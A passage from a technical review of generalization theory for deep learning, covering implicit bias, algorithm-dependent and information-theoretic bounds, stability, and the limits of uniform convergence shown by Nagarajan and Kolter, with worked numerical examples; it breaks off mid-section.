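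Wilson's main example on random labels comes from Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*. They used a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. Their version makes smooth functions the most likely before any data arrive, but it rules out no set of labels. On CIFAR-10 with the true labels, it reached 72.8% training accuracy and 54.3% test accuracy. With random labels, it reached 100% and 10.4%. The gap between training and test accuracy therefore grew from 18.5 points to 89.6, much as it did for the networks. Wilson says that this exactly reproduces the 2016 results, which is too strong, since the Gaussian process fitted only about three quarters of the true labels and the networks fitted all of them. The experiment does show that a model other than a neural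 network can fit noise and still do far better than chance on real labels.

Wilson and Izmailov then looked for a quantity that changes with the labels. The *marginal likelihood* is the probability that a model assigns to the observed training labels before learning from any of them. For n yes/no labels, the probabilities of the 2ⁿ possible labellings must add up to 1. A model that favours smooth functions gives relatively high probability to labellings in which similar images have the same label, so it must give very little to a typical random labelling.

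They estimated this quantity for the Gaussian process on two of the CIFAR-10 classes and for a neural network on all ten, and in both cases it fell as they replaced more of the labels with random ones. It therefore depends on the labels, unlike the VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and Wilson links it to a family of bounds that can be evaluated for networks. The dispute with Zhang and colleagues is narrower than the titles suggest, because both sides agree that measures that ignore the labels can't explain the results. Wilson objects that the 2021 article gives this other family of bounds only one sentence.

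The evidence still suggests only that the marginal likelihood falls as the labels get worse. Wilson and Izmailov had to approximate it in both cases, and the fall doesn't show that the corresponding bound is below 100%, or close to the network's actual test error.

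## The learning algorithm

When a network fits its training labels exactly, an enormous number of other networks in the same class usually do too. Some predict new examples well, and others do no better than guessing. The finite-class bound has to hold for the worst of them, but a training procedure tends to return some of these networks rather than others, even though nobody wrote that preference into it. This tendency is called *implicit bias*.

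### Gradient descent and the smallest fit

The standard example is linear regression with more weights than training examples. A hypothesis is a list of weights w, and its prediction w·x is the sum of the input's numbers multiplied by those weights. Gradient descent starts at w = 0 and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that reduces the squared error on the sample fastest. If it reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest norm (the length of w as a vector):

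1. On each example, the gradient of the squared error is a multiple of the input xᵢ. Since w starts at zero, it is always a weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. Let v be any other exact fit. It makes the same predictions as w on the training inputs, so v − w is perpendicular to every xᵢ, and therefore to w.
3. By Pythagoras, ‖v‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖v − w‖², so v is longer than w.

If the only training example has input (1, 2) and label 5, the weights (1, 2), (5, 0) and (−95, 50) all fit it exactly, and gradient descent ends at (1, 2). For a new input (1, 0), these weights predict 1, 5 and −95. Gradient descent ends at (1, 2) because of its starting point and the direction of its steps. From another starting point, it would end at the exact fit nearest to that point.

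A small norm helps only if the true relationship also has small weights, as expected from the no-free-lunch theorem. No comparably simple description of SGD's implicit bias is known for deep networks.

### Two ERM rules, one class

In yes/no classification, every ERM rule needs about the same number of examples in the worst case, up to a factor of ln(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) shows that this is not true when there are many possible labels.

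Take a domain of a million points. The labels are "*" and the name of every subset of the domain. For each subset A, the hypothesis f_A answers "A" on points inside A and "*" on points outside it, so the class has 2^1,000,000 members. Suppose that all points are equally likely and that the correct answer is "*" everywhere, which is the hypothesis for the empty set, f_∅. A learner draws 1,000 examples, all labelled "*". Any f_A whose set A contains none of the sampled points fits them perfectly. Here are two ERM rules:

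- The good rule returns f_∅ unless the name of a set appears among the labels, in which case it returns the hypothesis for that set. Here it returns f_∅, and its true error is 0.
- The bad rule, when all labels are "*", returns f_A with A equal to everything outside the sample. It is right on the points it was trained on and wrong on all others, so its true error is about 99.9%.

The finite-class bound gives both rules the same margin of 1,860 percentage points at 95% confidence. The faster-rate bound for a perfect fit is even looser.

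The good rule needs very few examples, whatever the correct hypothesis f_A is. If the sample contains a point in A, that point's label identifies A, so the rule returns f_A and makes no mistakes. Otherwise the rule returns f_∅, which is wrong exactly on the points in A. Its error is therefore above ε only if A has probability above ε and none of the n examples is in A. This happens with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ exp(−εn), which is at most δ once n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε. For an error of 1% at 95% confidence, 300 examples are enough, while the faster finite-class bound requires 69 million.

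This argument doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so the good rule also learns when the domain is infinite (with A restricted to finite sets and complements of finite sets). The bad rule never learns in that case, however many examples it gets. One ERM rule can therefore learn a class that another cannot, which is impossible in yes/no classification.

### Counting what the algorithm can return

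Daniely and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of hypotheses each rule considers for a given target. If the target is f_A, the good rule returns only f_A or f_∅. To get a bound, they take a pool of 2n examples labelled by the target, train the algorithm on every half of the pool, and count the different functions it returns, treating functions that agree on the pool as the same. Let Π be the largest count over all such pools. If some hypothesis in the class is perfect, then with probability at least 1 − δ, an ERM rule has true error at most 12 ln(2Π/δ)/n.

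The proof replaces the union bound over the class with one over this list:

1. Draw a second sample of n examples. If the returned hypothesis has true error at least ν, with ν not too small, then at least half the time it is wrong on a share of at least ν/2 of the second sample.
2. Once the 2n examples are fixed, which half served for training is random. The returned function is one of at most Π on the list.
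3. Because the rule fits its training half perfectly, all the mistakes of this function must fall in the other half. With νn/2 mistakes or more, a random split does this with probability at most 2^(−νn/2).
4. Add these probabilities over the list.

For the good rule, Π is 2, so with 1,000 examples the bound is 5.3% at 95% confidence. For the bad rule, every choice of half the pool gives a different function, so Π is at least about 10⁶⁰⁰ and the bound is necessarily useless.

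For algorithms that build a hypothesis by a series of small choices, one training run can be enough to calculate a bound. Langford and Blum (2003), in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, draw such an algorithm as a tree. Each node is a state of the algorithm, its branches are the choices open to it there, and each leaf is a finished hypothesis. They give the whole failure probability δ to the root and split it equally among the branches at each node. If the algorithm faced choice sets of sizes |C₁|, …, |C_d| on its way to h, then h gets a share δ/(|C₁|·…·|C_d|). The finite-class proof then works with these unequal shares, and the margin for h becomes

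sqrt((Σ ln|Cᵢ| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)),

or (Σ ln|Cᵢ| + ln(1/δ))/n if h fits the sample perfectly. The sum of the logarithms of the choices that the algorithm actually faced has replaced ln|H|. The tree must be fixed before the learner sees the data, but the learner only needs to record the sizes along one path.

Suppose the spam filter can now use any list of words from its 5,000-word dictionary, and marks an email as spam if it contains at least one of them. A greedy algorithm starts with an empty list. At each step, it either adds the word that catches the most remaining spam without marking a legitimate email as spam, or stops. Suppose it stops after three words and makes no mistakes on 2,440 emails. Including the choice to stop, it has made four choices, each among about 5,000 options. The sum of the logarithms is 34, so the bound on the true error is 1.5% at 95% confidence. The class has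 2^5,000 members, and the faster finite-class bound is 142%. For lists longer than about 400 words, the microchoice bound is worse than the finite-class bound, partly because it counts the same list again for every order in which the algorithm could have built it.

Splitting δ equally among the hypotheses amounts to guessing that the algorithm is equally likely to return each one. Langford and Blum note that if the learner knew the data distribution, the best share for each hypothesis in the perfect-fit case would be δ times the probability p(h) that the algorithm returns it. The ln|H| term in the bound would then become ln(1/p(h)). Its average is the entropy of the algorithm's output, which is at most ln|H| and is zero if the algorithm always returns the same hypothesis.

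### How much the output reveals about the sample

Entropy overstates the danger when an algorithm chooses partly at random, because randomness that has nothing to do with the sample can't cause overfitting. The *mutual information* I between the sample and the returned hypothesis corrects for this. It is the entropy of the output minus the entropy that remains, on average, once the sample is known. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, prove that for losses between 0 and 1 the expected generalization gap is at most

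sqrt(I / (2n)).

Their work extends a result that Russo and Zou proved for finite classes. The proof compares two ways of pairing a sample with a hypothesis. In the real pairs, the algorithm produced the hypothesis from that sample. In the shuffled pairs, the algorithm produced it from an unrelated sample.

1. For any function f, the mean of f over the real pairs is at most I plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(f) over the shuffled pairs. This is a standard inequality, and I enters because it measures how far the real pairs differ from the shuffled ones.
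2. Let f be λ times the generalization gap. In a shuffled pair the hypothesis does not depend on the sample, so the calculation from the proof of Hoeffding's inequality applies, and the logarithm is at most λ²/(8n).
3. The mean gap is therefore at most I/λ + λ/(8n). This is smallest at λ = sqrt(8nI), where it equals sqrt(I/(2n)).

Since I is at most ln|H|, the bound is at most sqrt(ln|H|/(2n)), which is the finite-class margin without its δ term. The bound reaches this maximum when the sample fully determines the output and the output is equally likely to be any member of the class.

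In the example with the million points, the good rule always returns f_∅, so I is 0, and both the expected gap and its bound are 0. If the correct hypothesis is some other f_A, the good rule has two possible outputs, so I is at most ln 2 and the expected gap is at most 1.9 percentage points. From the bad rule's output, one can tell exactly which points were in the sample, so I is about 7,900 and the bound is about 200 percentage points.

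The learner usually can't calculate the mutual information I, because it depends on the unknown distribution. The bound based on I also limits only the average gap. To guarantee a margin of ε with probability 1 − δ, Xu and Raginsky require (2/ε²)(I/δ + ln(2/δ)) examples. At δ = 5%, this formula multiplies I by 20, so the finite-class bound can be better when I is close to ln|H|.

Mutual information can also be infinite for a harmless algorithm. Suppose the learner estimates a quantity by averaging n continuously varying measurements, each between 0 and 1. The mutual information between the exact average and the sample is infinite, although replacing one measurement changes the average by at most 1/n. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) reviews remedies, such as measuring the information about one example at a time, and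 gives a case in which most bounds of this kind fail but older methods succeed.

### Choosing at random among the fits

A third ERM rule for the million points picks at random among all the hypotheses that fit the sample. Each of the unsampled points then belongs to the chosen set A with probability 1/2, so the true error is about 50%, halfway between the good rule and the bad one. A bound for this kind of rule has a short proof. Suppose K members of a finite class fit the sample perfectly, and the rule returns each with probability 1/K. With probability at least 1 − δ over both the sample and the choice, the true error is at most

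(ln|H| − ln K + ln(1/δ)) / n.

1. A hypothesis with true error q fits the whole sample with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Call its selection unlucky if (1 − q)ⁿ is below δK/|H|.
2. If the selection would be unlucky, then 1/K is below δ/(|H|(1 − q)ⁿ). The rule therefore makes an unlucky selection of this hypothesis with probability at most (1 − q)ⁿ · δ/(|H|(1 − q)ⁿ) = δ/|H|.
3. Over the whole class, the probability of an unlucky selection is at most δ. Otherwise (1 − q)ⁿ is at least δK/|H|, and since (1 − q)ⁿ ≤ exp(−qn), taking logarithms gives the bound.

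For the million points, K/|H| is about 2^(−1,000), because each sampled point must lie outside A. Step 3 then bounds the error at about 50.1%, which is almost exactly the true error.

Maurer (2025), in *Generalization of the Gibbs algorithm with high probability at low temperatures*, proves a more general result. The Gibbs algorithm returns each hypothesis with a probability proportional to exp(−βL̂(h)), possibly multiplied by a weight set in advance. At β = 0 it ignores the data, and as β grows it concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest training error. Maurer's bound replaces ln|H| with the smallest value, over all r, of

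βr + ln(1/share of hypotheses with training error at most L̂(h) + r).

When r = 1, the second term vanishes and the expression is at most β, so an algorithm that depends only weakly on its data generalizes on any distribution. When β is large, the result depends on how many hypotheses fit nearly as well as the one returned. Maurer calls this a cooperative effect, because a hypothesis gets a better guarantee when many others fit nearly as well.

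The share of the class that fits all the training labels differs between true and random labels. If the n yes/no labels are coin tosses, the share is 2⁻ⁿ on average, and the bound gives nothing better than guessing. On easy data the share can be much larger. For handwritten digits, Maurer estimates that with 10,000 examples, a share of about 4 in 10⁴⁴ would be enough for the bound to give a test error of 1%. A class could easily contain such a share, but no one could measure it by drawing hypotheses at random.

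Maurer's argument relies on the algorithm's randomness. Maurer acknowledges that the argument gives no indication of how a deterministic procedure such as plain gradient descent finds hypotheses that generalize.

### A separate complexity for each trained network

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) bound the gap of every fully connected network in a class, with a different margin for each. Up to constants and logarithms, and with some simplification, the margin is

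sqrt((1/n) Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) · r_{l−1}),

where the sum is over the layers, d_l is the width of layer l, and r_{l−1} is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably across the data. If a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs but its input features vary in only five directions, it contributes 10,000 to the sum, compared with its one million weights.

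The algorithm matters because it determines which networks the learner gets. In Li and Xu's experiments, SGD with momentum (which carries over part of the previous step) produced networks with low values of their complexity measure, and these values fell as the networks grew larger. The bound they prove also depends on features on unseen data. A version that uses only the training sample needs an extra condition, and they leave open whether natural properties of the features imply it.

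### Stability

Stability bounds do not count hypotheses at all. An algorithm is *β-uniformly stable* if replacing any one example in any training sample changes the loss on any test example by at most β. (This β has nothing to do with the β of the Gibbs algorithm.) Some versions remove the example instead. For a β-uniformly stable algorithm, the expected generalization gap is at most β:

1. The true error is the expected loss of the trained hypothesis on a fresh example z.
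2. Since z and the training example zᵢ come from the same distribution, we can swap them. So the true error is also the expected loss on zᵢ after training with z in its place.
3. The training error is the average loss on zᵢ after training with zᵢ included. For each i, the two losses differ by at most β.

Bousquet and Elisseeff gave a version in 2002 that holds with high probability, but its margin is of order (β + 1/n)·√n, which is useless once β reaches 1/√n. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduced the margin to sqrt(β + 1/n), and later work reduced it to β + 1/√n. Liu and Lu (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, proved that this last margin is the best possible up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 examples and β = 0.01, the three margins are about 1, 0.1 and 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms.

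Hardt, Recht and Singer proved in 2016 that for convex, smooth losses and small enough steps, T steps of SGD with step size α have stability β of at most 2αL²T/n, where L is the steepest slope of the loss. The proof compares two runs of SGD that make the same random choices on samples differing in one example. Each step picks the differing example with probability 1/n, and only then can the two sets of weights move further apart, by at most 2αL. With L = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 0.02 after one pass over the data and 0.2 after ten. This growth is a problem for networks trained until they fit every example. The argument also does not apply to networks' non-convex losses.

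*A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) describes classical stability as often uninformative for models that fit their data exactly. *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) looks for conditions under which deep networks that fit their data exactly with the smallest possible norm are still stable.

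The good rule for the million points shows how demanding uniform stability is. Suppose the sample contains only "*" labels, and we replace one example with a point b labelled with the name of the set {b}. The rule now returns the hypothesis for {b} instead of f_∅. The two hypotheses agree on 999,999 points, but the loss at b changes by 1, so β is 1, the largest possible value. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a less demanding version that averages over training samples but keeps the worst replacement and the worst test example. It wouldn't help here, because such a replacement has the same effect on almost every sample of "*" labels. The paper adds that calculating uniform stability for deep networks is usually intractable.

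Stability doesn't favour sensible hypotheses either. An algorithm that ignores its data is perfectly stable, and Ebtekar and colleagues note that the definition of stability doesn't favour any particular form of hypothesis.

### Learning without uniform convergence

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan showed in 2010 that stability can guarantee learning where uniform convergence fails. Their example, one of the cases on Ebtekar and colleagues' list, is estimating a mean from incomplete data. Suppose a questionnaire has 1,024 questions, and each respondent answers each question with probability 1/2. A hypothesis w is a list of 1,024 numbers with norm at most 1. Its loss on a respondent is the distance between w and the respondent's answers, counting only the questions they answered.

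Suppose every answer is 0. With ten respondents and 1,024 questions, there is a 63% chance that at least one question was skipped by all ten. The hypothesis that predicts 1 for that question and 0 for all others then has zero training error, but its true error is 1/2, because half of new respondents will answer the question. The same holds for n respondents and 2ⁿ questions, so if the number of questions is unlimited, uniform convergence fails at every sample size.

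A learner can still succeed by minimizing L̂(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖², the training error plus a penalty on long vectors. The penalty makes the objective rise by at least (λ/2)t² at distance t from its minimum. Replacing one respondent changes the difference between the objective's values at two points by at most 2/n per unit of distance, so the minimum moves by at most 2/(λn), which also bounds β. The penalty raises training error by at most λ/2. With λ = 2/√n, the expected true error is within 2/√n of the best possible. For 10,000 respondents that is 0.02, regardless of the number of questions.

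Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also proved that in this general setting a problem is learnable if and only if some procedure is stable on average and comes close to minimizing the training error. The example of the million points later showed that ordinary classification problems with many labels can also be learnable without uniform convergence.

### What no bound can do without the algorithm or the distribution

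Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that, when the sample is small compared with the VC dimension, no single formula that uses only the class, the sample and the returned hypothesis can give a tight bound for every algorithm and distribution.

The 200 students and their birthdays show why. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each birthday is odd or even, and the learner has 100 draws. One procedure gets the right list of birthdays from an outside source and returns it, so its true error is 0. Another picks at random among the lists that fit the draws, and its true error is about 30%. Both return a random list that fits the draws, so a formula that uses only the draws and the returned list can't distinguish them. Its estimate must be off by about 15 points or more for one of the two procedures. The general theorem guarantees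 that the estimate is off by about 12.5 points when the sample is half the VC dimension, for roughly half of all combinations of algorithm and distribution in the construction.

A formula that may use the algorithm can escape this particular trap. An algorithm that always returns the same hypothesis is easy to assess, since Hoeffding's inequality applies to its training error. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that a different limit remains. Consider parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in some fixed set of input bits is odd. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm favours a certain set of parities and returns one of them whenever one fits. If the correct parity is in the favoured set, the algorithm may well find it and have zero error. If the correct parity lies outside, a favoured one may still fit by chance, and its error is 50%. For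 deterministic algorithms with a suitable favoured set and at least six examples, but no more than the number of input bits, any estimate of the true error is off by at least 25 points more than 32% of the time for some correct parity. The same bias that lets the algorithm succeed on some distributions makes its success hard to verify from the sample. (Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier found a linear classifier for which bounds based on uniform convergence fail even when they take the algorithm into account.)

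These results concern bounds that are tight everywhere, so they don't show that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one could dismiss tightness everywhere as unimportant. They recommend that anyone proposing a new bound state for which distributions or algorithms it is meant to be tight.

*Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative result beyond parities. For any class with a large VC dimension d and samples of at most √d/10 examples, any algorithm that favours a certain set of hypotheses has no tight bound across some family of distributions. The paper also shows that a tight bound exists if removing several examples barely changes an algorithm's loss on the distributions in question.

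If we hold out 1,000 of 50,000 examples and train on the rest, the held-out error is close to the resulting model's true error. If the algorithm is stable, the model trained on all 50,000 has nearly the same true error. Gastpar and colleagues leave open whether similar lower bounds hold for sample sizes between about √d and nearly d.

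## Applying uniform convergence only to the models that training finds

Training has an implicit bias towards some fits, so an obvious repair for the finite-class bound is to apply uniform convergence only to the hypotheses that training finds. Many theorists tried this after the random-label experiment. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, defined the tightest bound that this approach could ever give. They then constructed a learning problem in which that bound is close to 100% even though the learner makes almost no errors.

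For a given procedure, distribution D and failure probability δ, the definition has three steps:

1. Choose a set of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. Call these the kept samples.
2. Let H_δ contain the hypotheses that the procedure returns on the kept samples, and no others.
3. Find the largest difference |L(h) − L̂(h)| over all h in H_δ, where L̂ may be the error on any kept sample, not only on the one that produced h.

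The *tightest algorithm-dependent bound* is the smallest value that step 3 can give for any choice in step 1. Shrinking H_δ further would not help, because the class would then miss the hypothesis that the procedure returns on some kept sample. No learner could write H_δ down, because it depends on the unknown D. The tightest bound serves as a lower limit on every bound that relies on two-sided uniform convergence.

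The repair works perfectly on the last section's million points when "*" is the correct answer everywhere. The good rule then always returns f_∅, so H_δ has one member and the bound is 0, compared with a finite-class margin of 1,860 percentage points.

### Memorized noise that does no harm

In Nagarajan and Kolter's problem, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has a few signal coordinates that depend on the label and a very large number D of noise coordinates that don't. One signal coordinate, with value 2y/√n for n examples, is enough to show the effect. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 32/D. With 1,000 examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates, the signal is ±0.063 and a typical noise coordinate is about 0.006 in size.

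The learner is a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero and takes a single gradient step. Its weight vector is then the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. To classify an input, the classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds up the results and predicts the sign of the total.

The weight on the signal coordinate is 1,000 × 0.063, or about 63, so the signal contributes 63 × 0.063 = 4 towards the right label on every example. The noise weights are the sum of 1,000 random vectors. A fresh input's noise is unrelated to these vectors, so the noise part of its total is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A training input's own noise vector is one of the 1,000 in the sum, so its product with itself adds its squared length, about 32, to the total.

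| Example | Signal part | Noise part | Total in favour of the right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh example | 4 | 0 ± 1 | 4 ± 1 |
| Training example | 4 | 32 ± 1 | 36 ± 1 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 ± 1 | −28 ± 1 |

The classifier gets a fresh example wrong only when the noise part falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 0.003% of the time. It gets every training example right, so the true gap is about 0.003 percentage points, even though most of the total on a training example comes from memorized noise.

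The last row of the table describes a "bad" sample S′, which has the same signals and labels as S but the opposite sign on every noise coordinate. The classifier trained on S misclassifies all 1,000 examples in S′. Yet S′ is exactly as likely as S, because the noise distribution is symmetric around zero.

### Why discarding a few samples does not help

The definition allows a share δ of samples to be discarded, but discarding the bad ones does not fix the bound, because every sample is bad for some classifier. For any one classifier, bad samples are extremely rare. The probability that 1,000 fresh examples all fall among the 0.003% that it gets wrong is about 10^(−4,500). But reversing the noise twice restores the original sample, so samples come in pairs, S and S′, and each is bad for the classifier trained on the other.

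With δ = 5%, a random S is discarded with probability at most 5%, and so is S′, since it has the same distribution. Both are therefore kept with probability at least 90%. H_δ then contains the classifier trained on S, which has a true error of 0.003% but an error of 100% on S′. The bound must also hold on S′, so it is at least 99.997 percentage points. Avoiding this would require discarding one sample from nearly every pair, or about half of all samples.

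Nagarajan and Kolter prove this in general. For any ε > 0 and any δ up to 1/4, if there are enough noise coordinates for the sample size, the true gap is at most ε and the tightest algorithm-dependent bound is at least 1 − ε. The bound is nearly 100% even if every classifier in H_δ has a true error below ε. Giving each hypothesis its own margin doesn't help either, because for most classifiers the kept samples include the bad one.

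The standard bound for linear classifiers also fails on this problem, though less dramatically. It is proportional to the length of the weight vector divided by √n. Here the weight vector has length 6√n, so the √n cancels, and the bound is as large with a million examples as with a thousand.

### Bounds that grew with the data

Nagarajan and Kolter suspected the method of proof because of an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, with SGD on one image at a time. They stopped training when the score of the correct digit exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99% of the training images. As the number of training images n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but two published bounds, one by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and one by Neyshabur and colleagues, grew like n^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test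 error fell by a factor of about 2.7, and the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8.

These bounds replace the number of parameters with a measure of the size of the weights, divided by √n. The measure includes the product, over all layers, of the largest factor by which each layer can stretch its input. In the experiment, this product grew roughly in proportion to n, which is faster than √n, so the bounds increased with n. Cruder bounds that count parameters are also vacuous, but they shrink as n grows. The growth of the product depended on how the networks were trained, and the bounds improved with larger batches.

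In a second experiment, Nagarajan and Kolter looked for bad samples for a trained network. The inputs were points in 1,000 dimensions, spread evenly over two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, and each point's label was the sphere it lay on. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n points, with n from 4,096 to 65,536, and its test error fell roughly like 1/√n. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample was as likely as the original, and the network misclassified all of it.

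Plots of the decision boundary suggest why. Around a random test point, the boundary mostly runs between the two spheres, as it should. Around a training point, it bulges far enough to include the nearest part of the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that SGD generally finds networks that are simple on a large scale but have small irregularities around the training data. The simplicity would make the networks generalize, and the irregularities would make uniform convergence fail. The two experiments don't prove this for networks in general.

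Some readers concluded that the 2019 paper had ended a whole line of research. One blogger took this view in 2026, and a few days later softened a broader pessimism about the field in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. The blogger had become more positive about theories of very wide networks, which have produced a practical method for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones. On uniform convergence, the blogger still called the 2016 and 2019 results "genuinely damning" for the older approaches. Several theorists have replied that the 2019 theorem rules out less than these readers think.

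### One-sided bounds

On the bad sample, a classifier with a tiny true error has a huge error. The usual concern is the reverse, a classifier that fits the sample but fails on fresh data. Bartlett and Long (2020), in *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation*, therefore object that the example concerns proving that a model is bad. Proving that a model is good requires only a one-sided bound, which limits how far L(h) can exceed L̂(h).

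Nagarajan and Kolter had acknowledged that their theorem does not cover one-sided bounds, but argued that existing proof techniques control both sides. They also showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the average error of a randomly drawn hypothesis and look one-sided, are nearly vacuous in their example too.

No construction of this type could defeat a one-sided bound. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) explain why in a footnote to *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*. If the procedure succeeds, then on all but a share δ of samples it returns a hypothesis with a true error of at most some small ε. If H_δ contains only the hypotheses returned on those samples, they all have a true error of at most ε, so none can have a true error more than ε above its training error. But this argument assumes that the procedure succeeds, which is what the bound was supposed to prove.

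A useful one-sided bound needs a class that can be described without already knowing which hypotheses are good. The usual candidate is a norm ball, the set of all weight vectors up to a certain length. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a regression problem with one or more signal coordinates and a practically unlimited number of junk coordinates, which have total variance λ and are unrelated to the label. The labels contain random noise of variance σ², so no predictor can have an expected squared error below σ². The shortest weight vector that exactly fits every noisy label uses the junk coordinates to absorb the noise. If λ grows more slowly than n, its expected squared error approaches σ².

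Reversing the junk coordinates produces a bad sample here as well. In the simplest case, there is no signal and the labels are pure noise. A predictor trained on the reversed sample then predicts −y on every original example with label y. It misses by 2y, so its error on the original sample is 4σ², while its true error is σ². The two-sided bound is therefore at least 3σ² however large n becomes, for a wide range of procedures that fit the data exactly.

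Zhou and colleagues also proved that over a norm ball large enough to contain the shortest exact fit, the largest two-sided gap grows without limit. They conjectured the same for the one-sided gap. Ebtekar and colleagues have now proved the conjecture, provided that there is at least one signal coordinate. Their proof can be followed with numbers. Let n = 10,000 and λ = 100, with one signal coordinate of variance 1:

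1. Among the many junk directions, choose the one whose values on the sample run opposite to the signal. On each training example its value is about −0.1 times the signal. On fresh examples it is practically zero.
2. Take a weight vector of length 1 that puts equal weight on the signal and on this junk direction. Its output has variance 0.5 on fresh examples, but only about 0.405 on the sample, where the junk cancels a tenth of the signal.
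3. The shortest exact fit has a squared length of about σ²n/λ = 100σ². The norm ball therefore has room for a predictor that differs from the correct one by this vector, scaled up to nearly that length. Its true error exceeds its training error by about 100σ² × 0.095 = 9.5σ².

If λ grows like √n, this gap grows like the fourth root of n. So the one-sided version still fails on the most natural class, even though the 2019 theorem does not apply to it.

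Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, rule out one-sided bounds for classification under a different condition, that the same class must work for at least two distributions with opposite correct answers. Nagarajan and Kolter's example easily meets this condition if the person who designs the bound doesn't know whether the signal coordinate is 2y/√n or −2y/√n. The class must then include the classifiers that training typically produces in either case.

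Reversing only the signals in a sample S from the original problem gives a typical sample from the opposite problem. A classifier trained on the reversed sample has the wrong sign on its signal weight. On S, the signal contributes −4 and the memorized noise contributes 32, so the classifier gets every example right. On fresh examples from the original problem, only the −4 remains, and the classifier is wrong 99.997% of the time. Its true error exceeds its training error by almost 1, so a one-sided bound for this class is as useless as a two-sided one. Glasgow and colleagues argue that their condition is natural because a designer may know, for example, that the data are linearly separable, but seldom knows the correct rule.

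### Only the hypotheses that fit

The predictor in Ebtekar and colleagues' proof has a training error of about 41σ². No procedure that fits its training data would return this predictor, so another repair is to require uniform convergence only for hypotheses with zero training error. The faster finite-class bound for a perfect fit already uses this old idea.

For the regression problem with junk coordinates, it is enough to restrict uniform convergence to short weight vectors that fit the training data exactly. Zhou and colleagues proved that among all exact fits whose length is at most α times the shortest, the largest true error approaches α²σ². If training finds an exact fit 10% longer than the shortest, its true error is therefore at most 1.21σ² in the limit. Both conditions are needed, because short vectors that don't fit can have enormous gaps between training and true error, and long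 vectors that fit can have arbitrarily large true error.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended this to linear regression with any normally distributed inputs. With high probability, every exact fit of length at most B has a true error of at most

B² · E‖x‖² / n,

times a factor that tends to 1 as n grows. Here E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. In the example with n = 10,000 and λ = 100, B² is about 100σ² and E‖x‖² is 101, so the expression is 1.01σ². The same norm ball contained a predictor with a gap of 9.5σ². Getting the constant right is essential, because a bound of 2σ² could not show that the predictor approaches the best possible error. An earlier result for much more general data had the same form, but with a factor of 200,000 and some logarithms in front.

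Koehler and colleagues' proof relies on the inputs being normally distributed. They see no reason why the result should not hold more widely, but they leave that open. Glasgow and colleagues report that Yang and colleagues found this kind of bound still loose for the shortest fit in a different model with randomly generated features.

Bartlett and Long's own theorem seems at first to contradict Koehler and colleagues' result. It covers any bound on the excess error of the shortest exact fit in linear regression that uses only the fitted predictor, n and δ. If such a bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and doesn't get sharply worse with more data, then on some harmless-looking normal distributions the excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, while the bound stays above a constant at least half the time.

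Bartlett and Long's proof compares two situations. In one, inputs vary continuously and never repeat. In the other, they come from a finite list, say one as long as the sample. About 37% of the listed inputs then appear exactly once in the sample, and the fit memorizes a single noisy label for each. When such an input comes up again, the expected squared error is 2σ² instead of σ², so memorizing raises the average error by at least 0.37σ². With continuous inputs, memorizing adds almost no error because no training input ever returns. The shortest fit depends only on the distinct inputs and their average labels, and Bartlett and Long adjust the label noise so that the fitted predictors look the same in both situations. A bound that depends only on the predictor must therefore be large enough to cover the finite list, even when the inputs are continuous.

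Koehler and colleagues reply that the bounds in this theorem can't use the training error, whereas their own bound works because it uses the fact that the training error is zero. They add that their bound limits the whole gap, not the excess error. They also assume normally distributed inputs, which excludes the finite list. The two results are therefore compatible, but together they imply that a good bound for an exact fit has to use some knowledge of the distribution.

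In classification, zero training error does not guarantee low test error even for short weight vectors, as the classifier with the reversed signal shows. Glasgow and colleagues replace it with a stronger condition on the *classification margin*, which is the lowest score that a weight vector of length 1 gives to the correct class on any training example. For inputs with a signal of size 1 and 400,000 noise coordinates of standard deviation 0.1, and a sample of 1,000, their approximate calculation gives the following comparison of four classifiers.

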